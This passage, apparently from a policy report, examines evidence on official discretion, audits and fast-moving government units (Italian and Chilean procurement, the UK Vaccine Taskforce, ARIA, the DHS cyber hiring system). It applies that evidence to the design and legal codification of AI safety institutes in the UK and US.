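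Some of the people investigated may be innocent, and some corrupt companies will have escaped attention. Investigations usually start with a complaint from a losing bidder, and there are fewer losing bidders when officials choose whom to invite. The police may therefore miss more corruption in the contracts where officials have the most freedom, so the true increase could be larger than 0.05%.

Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues (2017) reached a less favorable conclusion after studying public works that Italian municipalities put out to bid between 2009 and 2013, when a reform gave officials more discretion. After the reform, politically connected companies won a larger share of the contracts, and the winners were less productive than before. These effects were concentrated in places with more corruption and less competent politicians and officials. Public bodies with more discretion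 also complied less often with transparency rules.

Both studies could be right. A mayor can favor a friend's company without doing anything the police would investigate, so a count of investigated companies will miss much ordinary favoritism. A politically connected company may also do good work, and less productive winners could still finish on time.

### How audits changed purchasing in Chile

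A government might give officials discretion and then audit how they use it. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023), a study of Chile, shows how this can go wrong.

Chilean officials can buy through a public auction, which any qualified company may enter, or through a direct contract with a supplier they choose. The government wanted them to hold more auctions. In 2011 and 2012, the national comptroller used a secret score to help decide which public bodies to audit. A study compared bodies that scored just above a cutoff with bodies just below it. Those above were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited.

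Bodies just above the cutoff then spent 7 to 9 percentage points less of their money through auctions and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts. More than half of the increase in direct contracts was for purchases officials described as emergencies, a justification hard to check afterwards. New suppliers, large companies and companies from other regions won less often.

The comptroller had expected audits to encourage auctions, if they had any effect. To find out what had happened, the researchers had auditors record every check they made on 105 contracts:

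| Average per contract | Direct contract | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 19 | 51 |
| Infractions found | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Chance of a finding serious enough for formal investigation | 12% | 24% |

Auditors found a problem in about 9% of checks on both auctions and direct contracts, so officials do not seem to have been more careless with auctions. But an auction has more steps, which give an official more chances to make a mistake that an auditor will find. Officials could therefore avoid blame simply by choosing a direct contract.

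In a survey of 213 procurement officers, 66% expected a reprimand from their supervisor if an auditor found an infraction, while fewer than 20% thought criminal penalties, demotion or dismissal very likely. About three-quarters thought the consequences would be at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary for a year. Only 27% of the invited officers replied, and those who had suffered in an audit may have been more likely to reply.

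The researchers tested two other explanations. Officials might have relaxed because they expected no audit the following year, but bodies above the cutoff were just as likely to face another one. Audits might also have left officials too busy to run auctions, but the median officer spent only five hours on an audit.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Only about one in six bodies that crossed the cutoff was audited as a result, so the results imply that an audit cut the share of spending that went through auctions by 38 to 49 percentage points. Gerardino and colleagues warn that this figure is unreliable because the cutoff had too little effect on who was audited. The effect also halved in the second year. Prices rose by 10% to 15%, but only among products with comparable units whose purchases had shifted strongly away from auctions. Products with comparable units made up 2.2% of spending.

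Governments still have reason to audit, because other research that Gerardino and colleagues cite found that audits reduce corruption. Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors check the same number of steps in each kind of purchase, or look more closely at the reason an official gives for avoiding an auction. After seeing the study's results, the comptroller began auditing direct contracts more often.

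### When does discretion help?

Competition seems to be the best protection against favoritism. In Italy, letting officials choose the bidders did little visible harm as long as they invited enough of them. Decarolis and colleagues conclude in the version of that study published in 2025 that competition can preserve the benefits of discretion while limiting abuse. Arslan, Clark and Hu (2025), in *Auctions vs Negotiations under Corruption*, found that corruption in Chinese land sales affected auctions about as much as negotiated deals on average, but had less effect on auctions with healthy competition. An auction with one serious bidder may therefore protect the public no better than a private negotiation.

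Competence matters as well, though the evidence is less consistent. Baltrunaite and colleagues found the worst effects of discretion where officials were less able. Decarolis and colleagues cite a cross-country comparison in which limits on discretion were associated with better purchasing only where the public sector had low capacity. Nigeria does not fit this pattern neatly, because autonomy was associated with better results there even though its public sector ranked among the most corrupt in the world.

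One possible reason is that the studies measured different kinds of discretion. Letting a Nigerian engineer reorganize a building schedule without asking creates few new opportunities to steal, while letting an Italian official choose the bidders creates more. Another is that a weak government often has weak overseers, so moving a decision from an incompetent official to an equally incompetent supervisor adds a delay without improving the decision.

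The overseer's motives can therefore change whether more discretion improves results. In research by Brierley, cited by Decarolis and colleagues, closer oversight backfired when the politicians in charge were corrupt. The Chilean auditors, by contrast, were honest and well funded, but their checklist rewarded them for finding mistakes and did not account for what officials would do to avoid them. The evidence from Punjab suggests that slow approval alone can raise costs.

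Overseers also decide who gets discretion, which makes simple comparisons misleading. In Italy, officials whom the police suspected of corruption were 2.9 percentage points more likely to use the riskier kinds of contract, yet municipalities with at least one such official used them 1.9 points less often. Decarolis and colleagues think higher authorities limit discretion where they expect abuse. Honest officials in those places might also avoid using it for fear of attracting suspicion. In either case, officials with the most discretion work disproportionately in places that were already well run, so some of their success would have happened without it. The same caution applies to the "earned autonomy" that the Civil Service Commission gave the UK institute.

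### What carries over to testing AI

The findings apply most directly to an AI safety institution's purchases, such as computing time, which has a price and a delivery date just as a road does. If a slow approval chain raises the cost of supplies in Punjab, it could plausibly do the same for computers in London, even if the British reviewers are honest and have good reasons for their questions. The studies do not show how large the effect would be. British approvers may also catch more mistakes than those in Punjab, which would weaken the case for removing approval steps.

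Italy's main safeguard, competition between suppliers, may be harder for AI safety institutions to use. An official who wants a road repaired can invite seven builders, but a tester who needs a laboratory with security clearance and experience of dangerous viruses may find only one or two. The US center found five suppliers for its chemical and biological tests, so competition is sometimes possible. When it isn't, the institution could publish its reasons for choosing a supplier or ask an outside expert to review them, but none of these studies tested those substitutes.

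AI safety institutions recruit unusually able people, which is a reason to give them more discretion. The Italian findings concern competence at running public works, so they support discretion for specialists in the work they know and are weaker evidence for discretion in their other decisions. A gifted chemist, for example, may know nothing about negotiating a computing contract.

Chile's experience is relevant to hiring. An open competition for a civil service job leaves a long record of criteria, scores and rankings, while an exempt appointment may involve fewer steps. If auditors check every step of both, managers could come to prefer exemptions because they are safer for the manager as well as faster. No study shows this happening at the UK institute. The Commission reduced the risk by monitoring the exempt appointments, so managers who avoided a competition still faced scrutiny.

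The results are much harder to apply to the testing itself. A researcher can see whether a road is finished, but may never learn that testers missed a dangerous ability in a model. Counting published evaluations would reward quick and shallow ones. Counting the problems found would make testers look worse as companies' safeguards improved.

Serious mistakes are also too rare to study in the same way. Suppose testers miss a dangerous ability in 2% of evaluations under strict supervision and in 3% when they have more discretion. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 3,800 evaluations under each approach to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the US center has completed only dozens.

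A small increase in errors can also outweigh a large gain in speed. If each faster decision brings 1 unit of benefit and a leak of an unreleased model does 1,000 units of harm, one extra leak per 1,000 decisions cancels the whole benefit. Italy could accept a few more contracts for suspect builders in return for shorter delays, because one bad road does limited damage. The same trade might be a poor one when officials decide who may handle a dangerous model.

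Caution can also be a mistake, because a test that finishes after a model's release may come too late to prevent harm. An institution could give officials wide discretion over routine purchases, where mistakes cost little and are easy to see, but still require a second approval for access to models and weapons material. A government could test this wider discretion much as the researchers did in Punjab, by randomly assigning some routine purchases to a shorter approval chain and comparing their cost and speed with the rest.

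## What happened when governments built other new bodies in a hurry?

The taskforce that became the UK institute copied the Vaccine Taskforce, a unit that had bought vaccines three years earlier. People in Britain often cite that unit as an example of how fast officials can work when obstacles are removed. In the same months of 2020, other British officials used similar freedom to buy masks and gowns, and a court later ruled part of their method unlawful. Two slower experiments, a British research agency and an American hiring system, got their exemptions from legislators.

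### The Vaccine Taskforce

The British government created the Vaccine Taskforce inside the business department in April 2020, because it doubted that civil servants alone knew enough to secure a vaccine quickly. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, became its chair in May and reported directly to the prime minister. By December the taskforce had the equivalent of 202 full-time staff, 80 of whom came from outside the civil service.

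The taskforce began with about 190 vaccines in development around the world. It dropped those that could not start clinical trials in 2020, which left about 50. It then cut the list to 23 by considering how each vaccine might affect the immune system and whether the company could deliver on its promises. It began detailed checks on 12 of the 23, and after these checks it opened negotiations with six companies. It wanted several types of vaccine because any one of them might fail.

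The usual checks on spending stayed in place but became faster. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) found that each proposal still needed a full business case and an assessment by the department's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for the money. The Treasury raised the department's limit on a single investment from £70 million to £150 million, and the Cabinet Office raised its own limit on commercial purchases from £10 million to £50 million.

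A new panel of senior officials considered investments of up to £150 million. Its members from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office could approve a proposal for their departments on the spot. Larger investments went first to the department's existing committee and then to a panel of four ministers from the business department, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The committee cut its decision time from four weeks to between seven and nine days.

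The panels probably mattered more than the higher limits. The Treasury raised its limit only in September, after the government had signed its first vaccine contract, and by December 8 the officials' panel had considered just £165 million of proposals. The ministers' panel had approved all five vaccine contracts, with an expected cost of £2.9 billion. Westgarth also attributes the taskforce's speed to having finance, personnel and legal staff in one forum. Departments that could normally stop a purchase still could, but they had to do so in the same meeting.

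Some rules still applied in full. Public Health England, which normally bought vaccines, had the license that the law required, and the taskforce needed the agency's help to get its own.

The medicines regulator approved the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 2, and vaccination began six days later. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) cites an official estimate that vaccination may have prevented up to 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021. Britain would have bought vaccines in any case, so the UK Vaccine Taskforce can take credit only for the lives saved by earlier or larger supplies, which the estimate does not count separately. In its own account, the taskforce argued that signing deals before anyone knew which vaccines would work secured early doses and gave the health service time to prepare.

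Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, concluded that the government had worked "quickly and effectively", but his auditors also found weaknesses. The taskforce had not scored the vaccines on a common scale, which made its choices harder to compare. The five contracts cost an average of £580 million, about twice the original estimate. The bodies that run vaccination programs had no regular senior seat on the taskforce's main board until September. The government spent £93 million partly to open a vaccine factory a year early, but by August 2020 it expected to gain only two or three months.

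Accountability was also unclear for a while. The chair answered to neither the business department nor the health department. A senior official was responsible for the taskforce's performance, but the government did not settle the details of that job until November, after it had signed at least four of the five contracts.

The verdict might have been much harsher if the vaccines had failed. The government paid companies £914 million before the regulator had approved any vaccine. Only one contract provided for a full refund if the vaccine failed, and two provided for no refund at all. In June 2020 the business department estimated the chance of success at 26% to 77% and the benefits at £11 billion to £231 billion. If those were the benefits of a successful program, a 26% chance of success was worth as little as £2.9 billion, less than the £5.2 billion the department had requested, or as much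 as £60 billion. The gamble was probably a good one, but an official who cared mainly about avoiding blame could easily have refused it.

### Protective equipment and the priority lane

British procurement law already let public bodies award contracts without competition in cases of extreme urgency, so officials who bought protective equipment for hospitals needed no new exemption. In March 2020 the Cabinet Office issued guidance on how to use that power. By the end of July the government had awarded £10.5 billion of pandemic contracts without competition, most of it for protective equipment.

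The buyers had far more offers than they could check. They created a "high-priority lane" for suppliers recommended by ministers, members of Parliament, senior health staff and other officials, on the theory that these leads were more credible. Auditors counted how many suppliers from each route won a contract:

| Route | Suppliers | Won a contract | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority lane | 493 | 47 | 9.5% |
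| Ordinary route | 14,892 | 104 | 0.7% |

A supplier in the priority lane was therefore almost 14 times as likely to win a contract. This does not prove favoritism, because a hospital director might recommend only companies she knew to be good. But buyers did not always record who had recommended a company, so nobody could fully test that explanation. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* found adequate records for some purchases, but the records for others did not properly explain important decisions or show how officials had dealt with conflicts of interest.

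Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, took the government to court. In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the government had broken its legal duty to treat suppliers equally, because the lane gave some of them earlier attention without an objective reason. The judge also thought the two companies whose lane contracts she examined would very likely have won them anyway, because they offered such large quantities. The ruling did not cancel the contracts.

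The health department later reduced the value of its stock by £8.7 billion. More than half of the reduction came from a fall in market prices after the panic ended, a loss that better buyers could not have avoided entirely. The rest included losses on equipment that was faulty, unsuitable for hospitals or unlikely to be used before it expired.

Both teams bought without ordinary competition, so its absence does not explain why one did so much better than the other. A more likely reason is the number of sellers. The taskforce could study 23 vaccines in some depth, while the equipment buyers faced more than 15,000 offers. If each offer took an hour to check, forty people would have needed almost ten weeks to check them all. The buyers had to sort the offers somehow, but they could have done so by quantity, delivery date and proof of quality before considering who had recommended each company.

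The taskforce had also hired people who knew its market. But the equipment team took in civil servants from across government at short notice, and many of them had never bought medical supplies. An independent regulator also had to approve vaccines before anyone could use them, whereas hospitals sometimes found faults in gowns that the government had already paid for.

Personal connections were common in both cases. The taskforce recruited partly by asking industry advisers to introduce people, and 38 of its members had registered at least one conflict of interest by December 2020. But the taskforce's managers and the department's personnel staff shared an updated register every week, so they at least knew whose interests to watch. Keeping a register like this takes little time, so the equipment buyers could have kept similar records without slowing down much.

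### ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that has a high chance of failing but would be very valuable if it worked. Ministers announced the agency in February 2021, Parliament passed the Act creating it a year later, and it began work in January 2023. The Act exempted ARIA from public procurement rules and from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request information held by public bodies. ARIA's Act also prevented ministers from dissolving the agency for ten years.

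Ministers argued that ARIA would have few staff and that answering freedom of information requests would distract them from funding research. They also thought that ordinary tendering would be too slow for an agency that had to commission unusual research at short notice. Opposition members replied that a body with £800 million of public money and so much freedom needed more openness than usual. They pointed out that DARPA, the American defense research agency that ministers wanted to imitate, has to answer requests under the US freedom of information law. Parliament kept ARIA's exemptions from freedom of information law and ordinary tendering rules.

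The opposition had the better argument on freedom of information. DARPA's record suggests that an agency can fund risky research without an exemption from freedom of information law, and Britain's law applies even to parish councils with one part-time clerk. The argument for the procurement exemption was stronger, because sometimes only one team can do the work, as with OpenBind.

ARIA is less secretive than the debate might suggest. It answers requests under a separate law on environmental information, and anyone dissatisfied with an answer can complain to the Information Commissioner. People can also ask its parent department, or a university it funds, about their dealings with ARIA. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits its accounts. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) went to Parliament in July 2026.

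ARIA also runs competitions when it doesn't have to. In a list of planned purchases, ARIA (2026) proposed a competition for an £8.3 million contract to support its brain technology program and another for a related £1.3 million contract. It planned to buy £35,000 of transcription software directly. The dates suggest that the larger contract would start about three months after its competition opened. The US center's purchase of outside testing took nine months, although that was for a different kind of work. A few planned purchases cannot show how ARIA behaves in general, but they suggest that officials with an exemption may keep the parts of the ordinary rules that they find useful.

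It is too early to judge whether these freedoms have produced better research, because ARIA's three-year contracts are for work that may take a decade to prove useful. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023–24*, the chairman called the agency "a true startup within the public sector", but startups usually find out within a few years whether customers want their product. ARIA's auditors can confirm that it spent money properly, but not that it chose the right projects.

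The agency's clearest embarrassment so far has been the conflict of interest of its former chair, Matt Clifford, who resigned after taking a role at Anthropic. Procurement and freedom of information rules would not have prevented it, but an agency that can choose recipients without a competition has more reason than most to be strict about its leaders' outside interests.

### The Cyber Talent Management System

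The US Department of Homeland Security had trouble hiring cybersecurity specialists, so in December 2014 Congress let it create its own personnel system for them, exempt from large parts of federal hiring and pay law. The department issued the regulation for this system in August 2021 and opened it as the Cyber Talent Management System that November, almost seven years after Congress authorized it.

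Hiring was slow at first. Nextgov's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022) reported that the system had brought in four employees in nine months, while the department hoped to make 150 job offers by the end of September. The total reached about 80 by April 2023, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). A year later it was 189, from nearly 25,000 applications, according to *Testimony of Eric Hysen* (2024). Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, told Congress that the department still had nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies.

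The exemption removed the old rules without supplying new ones. DHS's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021) explains that the department stopped using the government's standard job grades for these posts and designed its own pay ranges, tests and career levels. The department received about $62 million for this between 2016 and 2021, before it had hired anyone. That is roughly $328,000 for each of the first 189 employees, although the figure falls with every new hire. Hysen defended the ambitious redesign because he thought removing one step or adding a pay grade would not have made the department competitive, but he admitted that the launch took too long.

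A 2019 audit, described in HSToday's *DHS Readiness at Risk Without Cybersecurity Workforce Assessment and Strategy*, found that the department also lacked ready figures on how many cybersecurity staff each of its agencies had hired and how many posts were vacant. The inspector general partly blamed Congress, which had passed three overlapping laws on the department's workforce in a short time. When the system finally opened, it attracted many beginners but had only about 75 entry-level positions for them.

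Security clearance, which the exemption did not cover, was another obstacle. Hysen said that vetting sometimes determined how quickly new employees could start. A specialist at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, said in CBS News' *Cybersecurity agency's top recruits decimated by DOGE cuts* that she had waited 13 months from her offer letter to her first day.

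The same department hired somewhat faster for its AI Corps, a team of specialists that it announced in February 2024 and wanted to expand to 50 people. By late June, seven had started and 19 more were completing the paperwork. These are small numbers, but the corps did not have to wait for a new personnel system. The UK institute avoided a similar wait through its Class Approvals.

The 2014 law, quoted by FindLaw, put everyone hired under the system on probation for three years, while most new federal employees served one. Congress probably meant this to balance the department's greater freedom in hiring. In February 2025 CISA fired 130 probationary employees. A former personnel officer told CBS News that the list of probationary staff he had to compile included more than 100 people hired through the system. CISA had 142 employees hired that way and did not disclose how many of them it fired.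 Weeks later, under a court order, the agency began contacting fired employees, according to another CBS News report.

The system survived and was still in the official online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS)* (2021), in July 2026. Nextgov's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the immigration enforcement agency said it would use the system more to hire technology staff as it expanded deportations. FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge* reports that the inspector general later counted several hundred hires since 2021, compared with an estimate of 2,000.

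In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Congress that it gives his department authority and that the department then writes rules that "sometimes handicap ourselves", according to MeriTalk's *Mullin* (2026). This resembles Pahlka's "cascade of rigidity", though Mullin was speaking about the department in general. CISA has since waived its hiring limits. In November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire 400 more, but the agency still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). Clearance remained slow. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026) reported that about 250 recruits were waiting for it in September.

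### Comparing the four

| | Vaccine Taskforce | Protective equipment | ARIA | Cyber Talent Management System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Extreme | Extreme | Low | A long-standing shortage |
| Sponsor | Prime minister, through the chair | Health department and Cabinet Office | Ministers, then Parliament | Congress, then the department's personnel office |
| Goal | An approved vaccine as soon as possible | Enough usable equipment within weeks | Breakthroughs that nobody can specify in advance | Skilled staff, but with poor data on which jobs to fill |
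| Staff | Many industry specialists | Mostly civil servants new to the market | Research specialists | Personnel officials designing a new system |
| Checks afterwards | Audit within eight months | Audits and a court case | Yearly audit, limited access to documents | Inspector general and Congress |

Urgency seems to make officials act, but it does not make them act well, since both pandemic teams had it. It may matter mainly because officials get more blame for doing nothing when a problem is urgent. Hospital shortages were obvious to the public in spring 2020, while few people outside the Department of Homeland Security would have noticed another month without a new personnel system.

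The sponsor's effect is harder to separate from that of urgency. The taskforce had the prime minister's attention and could bring four ministers together to decide on a purchase. Congress gave the American department much broader legal freedom, but a law cannot ensure that regulations are written on time or that managers fill empty posts. Legislation has a different advantage in ARIA's case, because it makes the agency hard for a new minister to close. The American department's employees had no such protection, because the law that exempted them from ordinary hiring rules also made them easier to dismiss.

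The taskforce also had a more definite goal than an AI safety institution has, because a regulator would decide whether each vaccine worked and everyone could count the doses. It could offer companies billions of pounds for something they wanted to sell, whereas the UK institute has little to give them beyond useful test results. An AI safety institution modeled on the taskforce, with an equally energetic chair, might still get less from companies.

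Skilled staff mattered most where officials had to judge something unfamiliar, as both pandemic teams did. Skill explains less of the American system's slow start, since its problem was that the specialists it wanted had not yet arrived.

Later scrutiny does not seem to have slowed the taskforce much. The National Audit Office examined its work while it was still negotiating contracts, and agreed not to publish individual prices because doing so would have weakened the taskforce's bargaining position. Auditors need records to do this work, however. CISA ran a separate bonus scheme to retain staff with rare skills, which received more than $138 million over five years. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025) describes an audit that found the agency had kept poor records and paid bonuses to people without those skills.

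### The fast units that nobody remembers

These four cases are not a fair sample of what happens when governments relax their rules. The Vaccine Taskforce is famous because it succeeded, and the priority lane because it led to a scandal over billions of pounds. Books and audits usually don't cover a small unit that gets an exemption, achieves little and closes two years later.

This could make fast units look much better than they are. Suppose governments create 100 of them and 30 succeed. If people write about half of the successes but only one in ten of the failures, a reader will find 15 successes and seven failures, and may conclude that about two-thirds of such units work, when only 30% do. Scandals have the opposite effect because they make failures more visible, but only when the failure is large or someone seems to have profited.

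Accounts of a successful unit can also credit the wrong features. Former members of the taskforce naturally remember the outside chair and the quick decisions. Some failed units probably had those too, and without a record of those units, no one can tell how often an outside chair helps. A government could investigate this by listing every body it had granted an exemption in the past 20 years, including those that no longer exist, and checking what each had promised and delivered.

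## What strategies do reformers use to change an institution's design?

People who want to make an AI safety institution faster or stronger can try to win a single decision, change the institution itself or change the rules for the whole government. Informal methods need only a few people to agree, but their effects rarely last. The table begins with the least formal methods.

| Strategy | What it mainly relieves | Who has to agree | What ends it |
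|---|---|---|---|
| Public deadline | Procedure | A minister willing to make a public promise | The date passes |
| Appeal to a minister's adviser | Procedure | The adviser and the minister | Either of them leaves |
| Outside endorsement | Procedure and politics | Respected outsiders | They withdraw their support |
| Overriding legal advice | Procedure | A minister, often the secretary of state | A tribunal rules against the decision |
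| Small unit with special freedoms | Procedure | The prime minister's office and whoever controls pay and hiring | A new leader withdraws the freedoms |
| Codification | Politics, and money if funds follow | Congress and the president | Another law or an expiry date |
| Move to another department | Politics | The government's leader, or legislators if a law fixes the location | Another move |
| Licensed private auditors | Legal power and money | Congress and the president | Another law |
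| Reserve of outside experts | Procedure and money | Congress, agencies and the experts' employers | Funding stops |
| Repeal of general rules | Procedure | Legislators and central personnel offices | New rules accumulate |

### Getting one decision through

In an interview with Hashemi for *How to make government work*, Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, recommends using a "forcing function", a public event that obliges the government to finish something by a fixed date. His main example was the 2023 Bletchley summit, which officials had to make work because the prime minister was hosting and other leaders were coming. Westgarth used London Tech Week in a similar way. The science department was desperate for news to announce there, which helped Westgarth's team get a fellowship in AI for science onto the list of announcements.

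A deadline makes delay embarrassing but leaves every rule in place. The cautious official, who weighs blame for a failure nine times as heavily as credit for a success, approves a proposal only if its chance of success is above 90%. If a deadline means she would also be blamed for blocking a good proposal, and she weighs that blame eight times as heavily as the credit, her threshold falls to 50%. Once the deadline passes, it returns to 90%. This fits de Zoete's advice to plan several deadlines, such as a speech, an event and a report, and to return to the subject every week. In his experience, people too often make one speech and assume the work is done.

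He also advises ministers to start with things their own department controls, because anything that needs other departments is much harder. For the UK institute, this means a deadline might speed up a contract for computing time, but a British minister cannot set one for an American company's release of a model. Deadlines also favor work that looks good at a public event. They help an institution most when someone uses the occasion to get something permanent, as Rishi Sunak did at Bletchley when he turned his taskforce into an institute.

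A more discreet tactic is to skip the usual chain and go straight to a minister's special adviser. Westgarth found this useful when the department had many competing proposals for its unspent annual budget. One WhatsApp message from the right adviser to the right minister could achieve more than six months of formal process could. Colleagues may resent an official who goes around them, but Westgarth could take that risk more easily as a secondee who would soon leave. The tactic also carries risks for the public, because reading proposals on the basis of personal contacts can resemble the priority lane for protective equipment, and a private message may leave auditors little to examine.

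Endorsements from outside government are easier to defend because everyone can see them. OpenBind, the drug-discovery project, gained real momentum only after Nobel laureate David Baker and Isomorphic Labs endorsed it in writing and committed to join. An official who cannot judge the science can point to such an endorsement if the project fails, so she expects less blame. This tactic is harder for AI safety institutions to use because many of the outsiders who best understand their work are employed by the companies they test. OpenAI's public support for a stronger US center may help persuade Congress, but it could also make people wonder what the company expects in return.

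Sometimes the obstacle is legal advice. Westgarth describes concerns that the science department would break subsidy rules if it supported a promising British startup. Ministers can overrule their lawyers' advice on a subsidy, and the hesitation ended when a minister did so and accepted responsibility. The minister then takes the blame instead of the official, but a competitor can still challenge the subsidy before a tribunal. Westgarth suggests that officials first seek a second opinion, for instance from lawyers in the Attorney General's Office, because other lawyers sometimes disagree with cautious advice.

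A minister's support is more useful for getting a single decision made than for changing an organization's habits. When ministers asked public bodies how they would help deliver the government's AI plan, one agency sent back slides covering the plan's fifty recommendations. For each one, the agency said, in effect, that it would keep funding what it already funded. Westgarth's charitable explanation is that ministers and their priorities change so often that an agency gains little by reorganizing around the latest priorities.

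### A small unit beside the old one

A reformer with a strong sponsor can set up a new team that is exempt from some of the usual rules. The data science team at Number 10, which dates from the pandemic, is now expanding its AI engineering work on what one of its managers calls an "insurgency model". According to *Rewiring the State*, a talk to AI engineers (Mulgrew, 2026), the team has a mandate from Number 10 to go into departments. It can pay market rates "within reason", choose its own projects and run its own recruitment, which concentrates on technical skill. It accepts about one applicant in 130 and hires only people from outside government, so it does not take specialists from other departments.

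Mulgrew said the Cabinet Office was about to pay outside lawyers £1.5 million to analyze all of Britain's statutes, but then one of the team's engineers spent a couple of weeks with government lawyers and built a tool for the job. The team also expected to launch a public service two months after thinking of it, whereas an ordinary project might spend a year or more on preliminary research. The talk was a recruitment pitch, though, and nobody has published a comparison of the tool's legal analysis with what the lawyers would have produced.

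The team lent fellows to the UK institute in its early days, and they helped set up its cybersecurity work. One fellow, Harry Coppock, led work on Inspect, the institute's software for testing what AI agents do in an isolated environment.

This design eases procedural burdens, and a mandate from Number 10 also helps in disputes with departments. But Mulgrew warned that people from the technology industry overestimate what political backing can do. He said it isn't enough to get access to departments' data, because if it were, everybody would be doing it.

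Relying on a sponsor is risky because the sponsor may leave. The team has survived several changes of prime minister since the pandemic, so it does not depend on one person. Its special freedoms are more fragile, because a new leader could keep the team but put its next recruits on ordinary pay.

The team has protected some of its work by spreading it to other departments. Its fellows made up most of the founding technical staff of the Incubator for AI, which now belongs to the science department, and a former fellow founded a similar team at the Ministry of Justice. Teams like these can outlast their original sponsor because a department supports them, but they may also come under that department's ordinary rules. Formal exemptions are more secure, especially when they are set in statute. The Civil Service Commission could withdraw the UK institute's Class Approvals, but ministers would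 need Parliament's agreement to remove ARIA's statutory freedoms.

### Writing the US center into law

The British government has promised to put the UK institute into law, and Congress already has a detailed bill that would do the same for the US center. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) on June 18, 2026, with one Democratic and three Republican cosponsors. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

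Obernolte argues mainly for continuity. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he called it unhealthy for every new administration to create a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that Congress should codify the center but wanted it to concentrate on standards, while Obernolte stressed model evaluations. Both men can support the same bill because it includes both tasks, so codifying the center would not settle which task it puts first.

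The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee adopted with some additions, would establish the center within NIST and give it a director within three months. Companies would still decide whether to let the center test their models, and the director would have no power to make or enforce rules.

The bill would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on appointments and pay. The limit on their pay is tied to the vice president's salary, which was officially nearly $290,000 in 2025, compared with the $195,200 ceiling for most federal professionals. Paying 15 people the maximum would cost about $4.3 million a year, or 22% of the $20 million the bill authorizes.

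Several of the center's troubles in 2026 could happen again under this law. The secretary would appoint the director, and nothing in the text would stop the White House from forcing the director out, as it did with Collin Burns. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so officials could keep them private if the director agreed.

The most useful provision might be the one requiring the president's staff to include the center's director whenever they bring agencies together on AI policy. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. In June the director was not among the officials named as taking part in the first discussions of Anthropic's models. The new rule would have strengthened the director's claim to take part, although a series of phone calls among presidential advisers might not count as a formal process.

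The bill would also bar the center from publishing information a company had given it unless the company consented, and bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. This could make companies more willing to share what they know. But if a company's records showed that a model's safeguards had failed, the center could advise the White House, while the Commerce Department probably could not rely on those records to restrict the model. It is unclear who asked for this clause. Terry Moe's theory predicts this kind of constraint when an agency needs legislation, because the businesses it deals with get a chance to influence the text.

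The protection against politics would also be temporary, because the section expires five years after it becomes law. Opponents would need a new law to abolish the center before then, but the center would lose its legal basis afterward unless its supporters passed another law to keep it. The bill authorizes money through fiscal 2032, but if it became law at the end of 2026, the center's legal basis would lapse about three months into that fiscal year.

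### The $100 million amendment

An authorization permits Congress to provide money, but a separate appropriations law has to provide it. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year, twice the center's current appropriation, for six years. An earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft's total would be $300 million, compared with $120 million in H.R. 9363.

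Press accounts differ on why the committee did not adopt the larger figure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that a procedural rule stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The rule keeps bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

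The House Science Committee's record lists the $100 million amendment as withdrawn, which confirms Roll Call's account of the meeting. The ceiling may still explain why Obernolte withdrew it. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported more money but warned against authorizing the center in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte most likely used the amendment to make his case in public and withdrew it because passing it would have caused trouble later. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, according to FedScoop.

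Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have let the center hire more than 15 experts under the special rules. Meanwhile, the committee expanded the center's duties to include work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking AI that carries out AI research by itself, but it added no money for any of these.

### Moving the center

Some lawmakers think the Commerce Department is the wrong place for the center, because its job of promoting economic growth may conflict with reporting that a valuable product is dangerous. Transformer reported that members had discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as alternatives. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department has expertise in military uses of AI, and the State Department has expertise in diplomacy.

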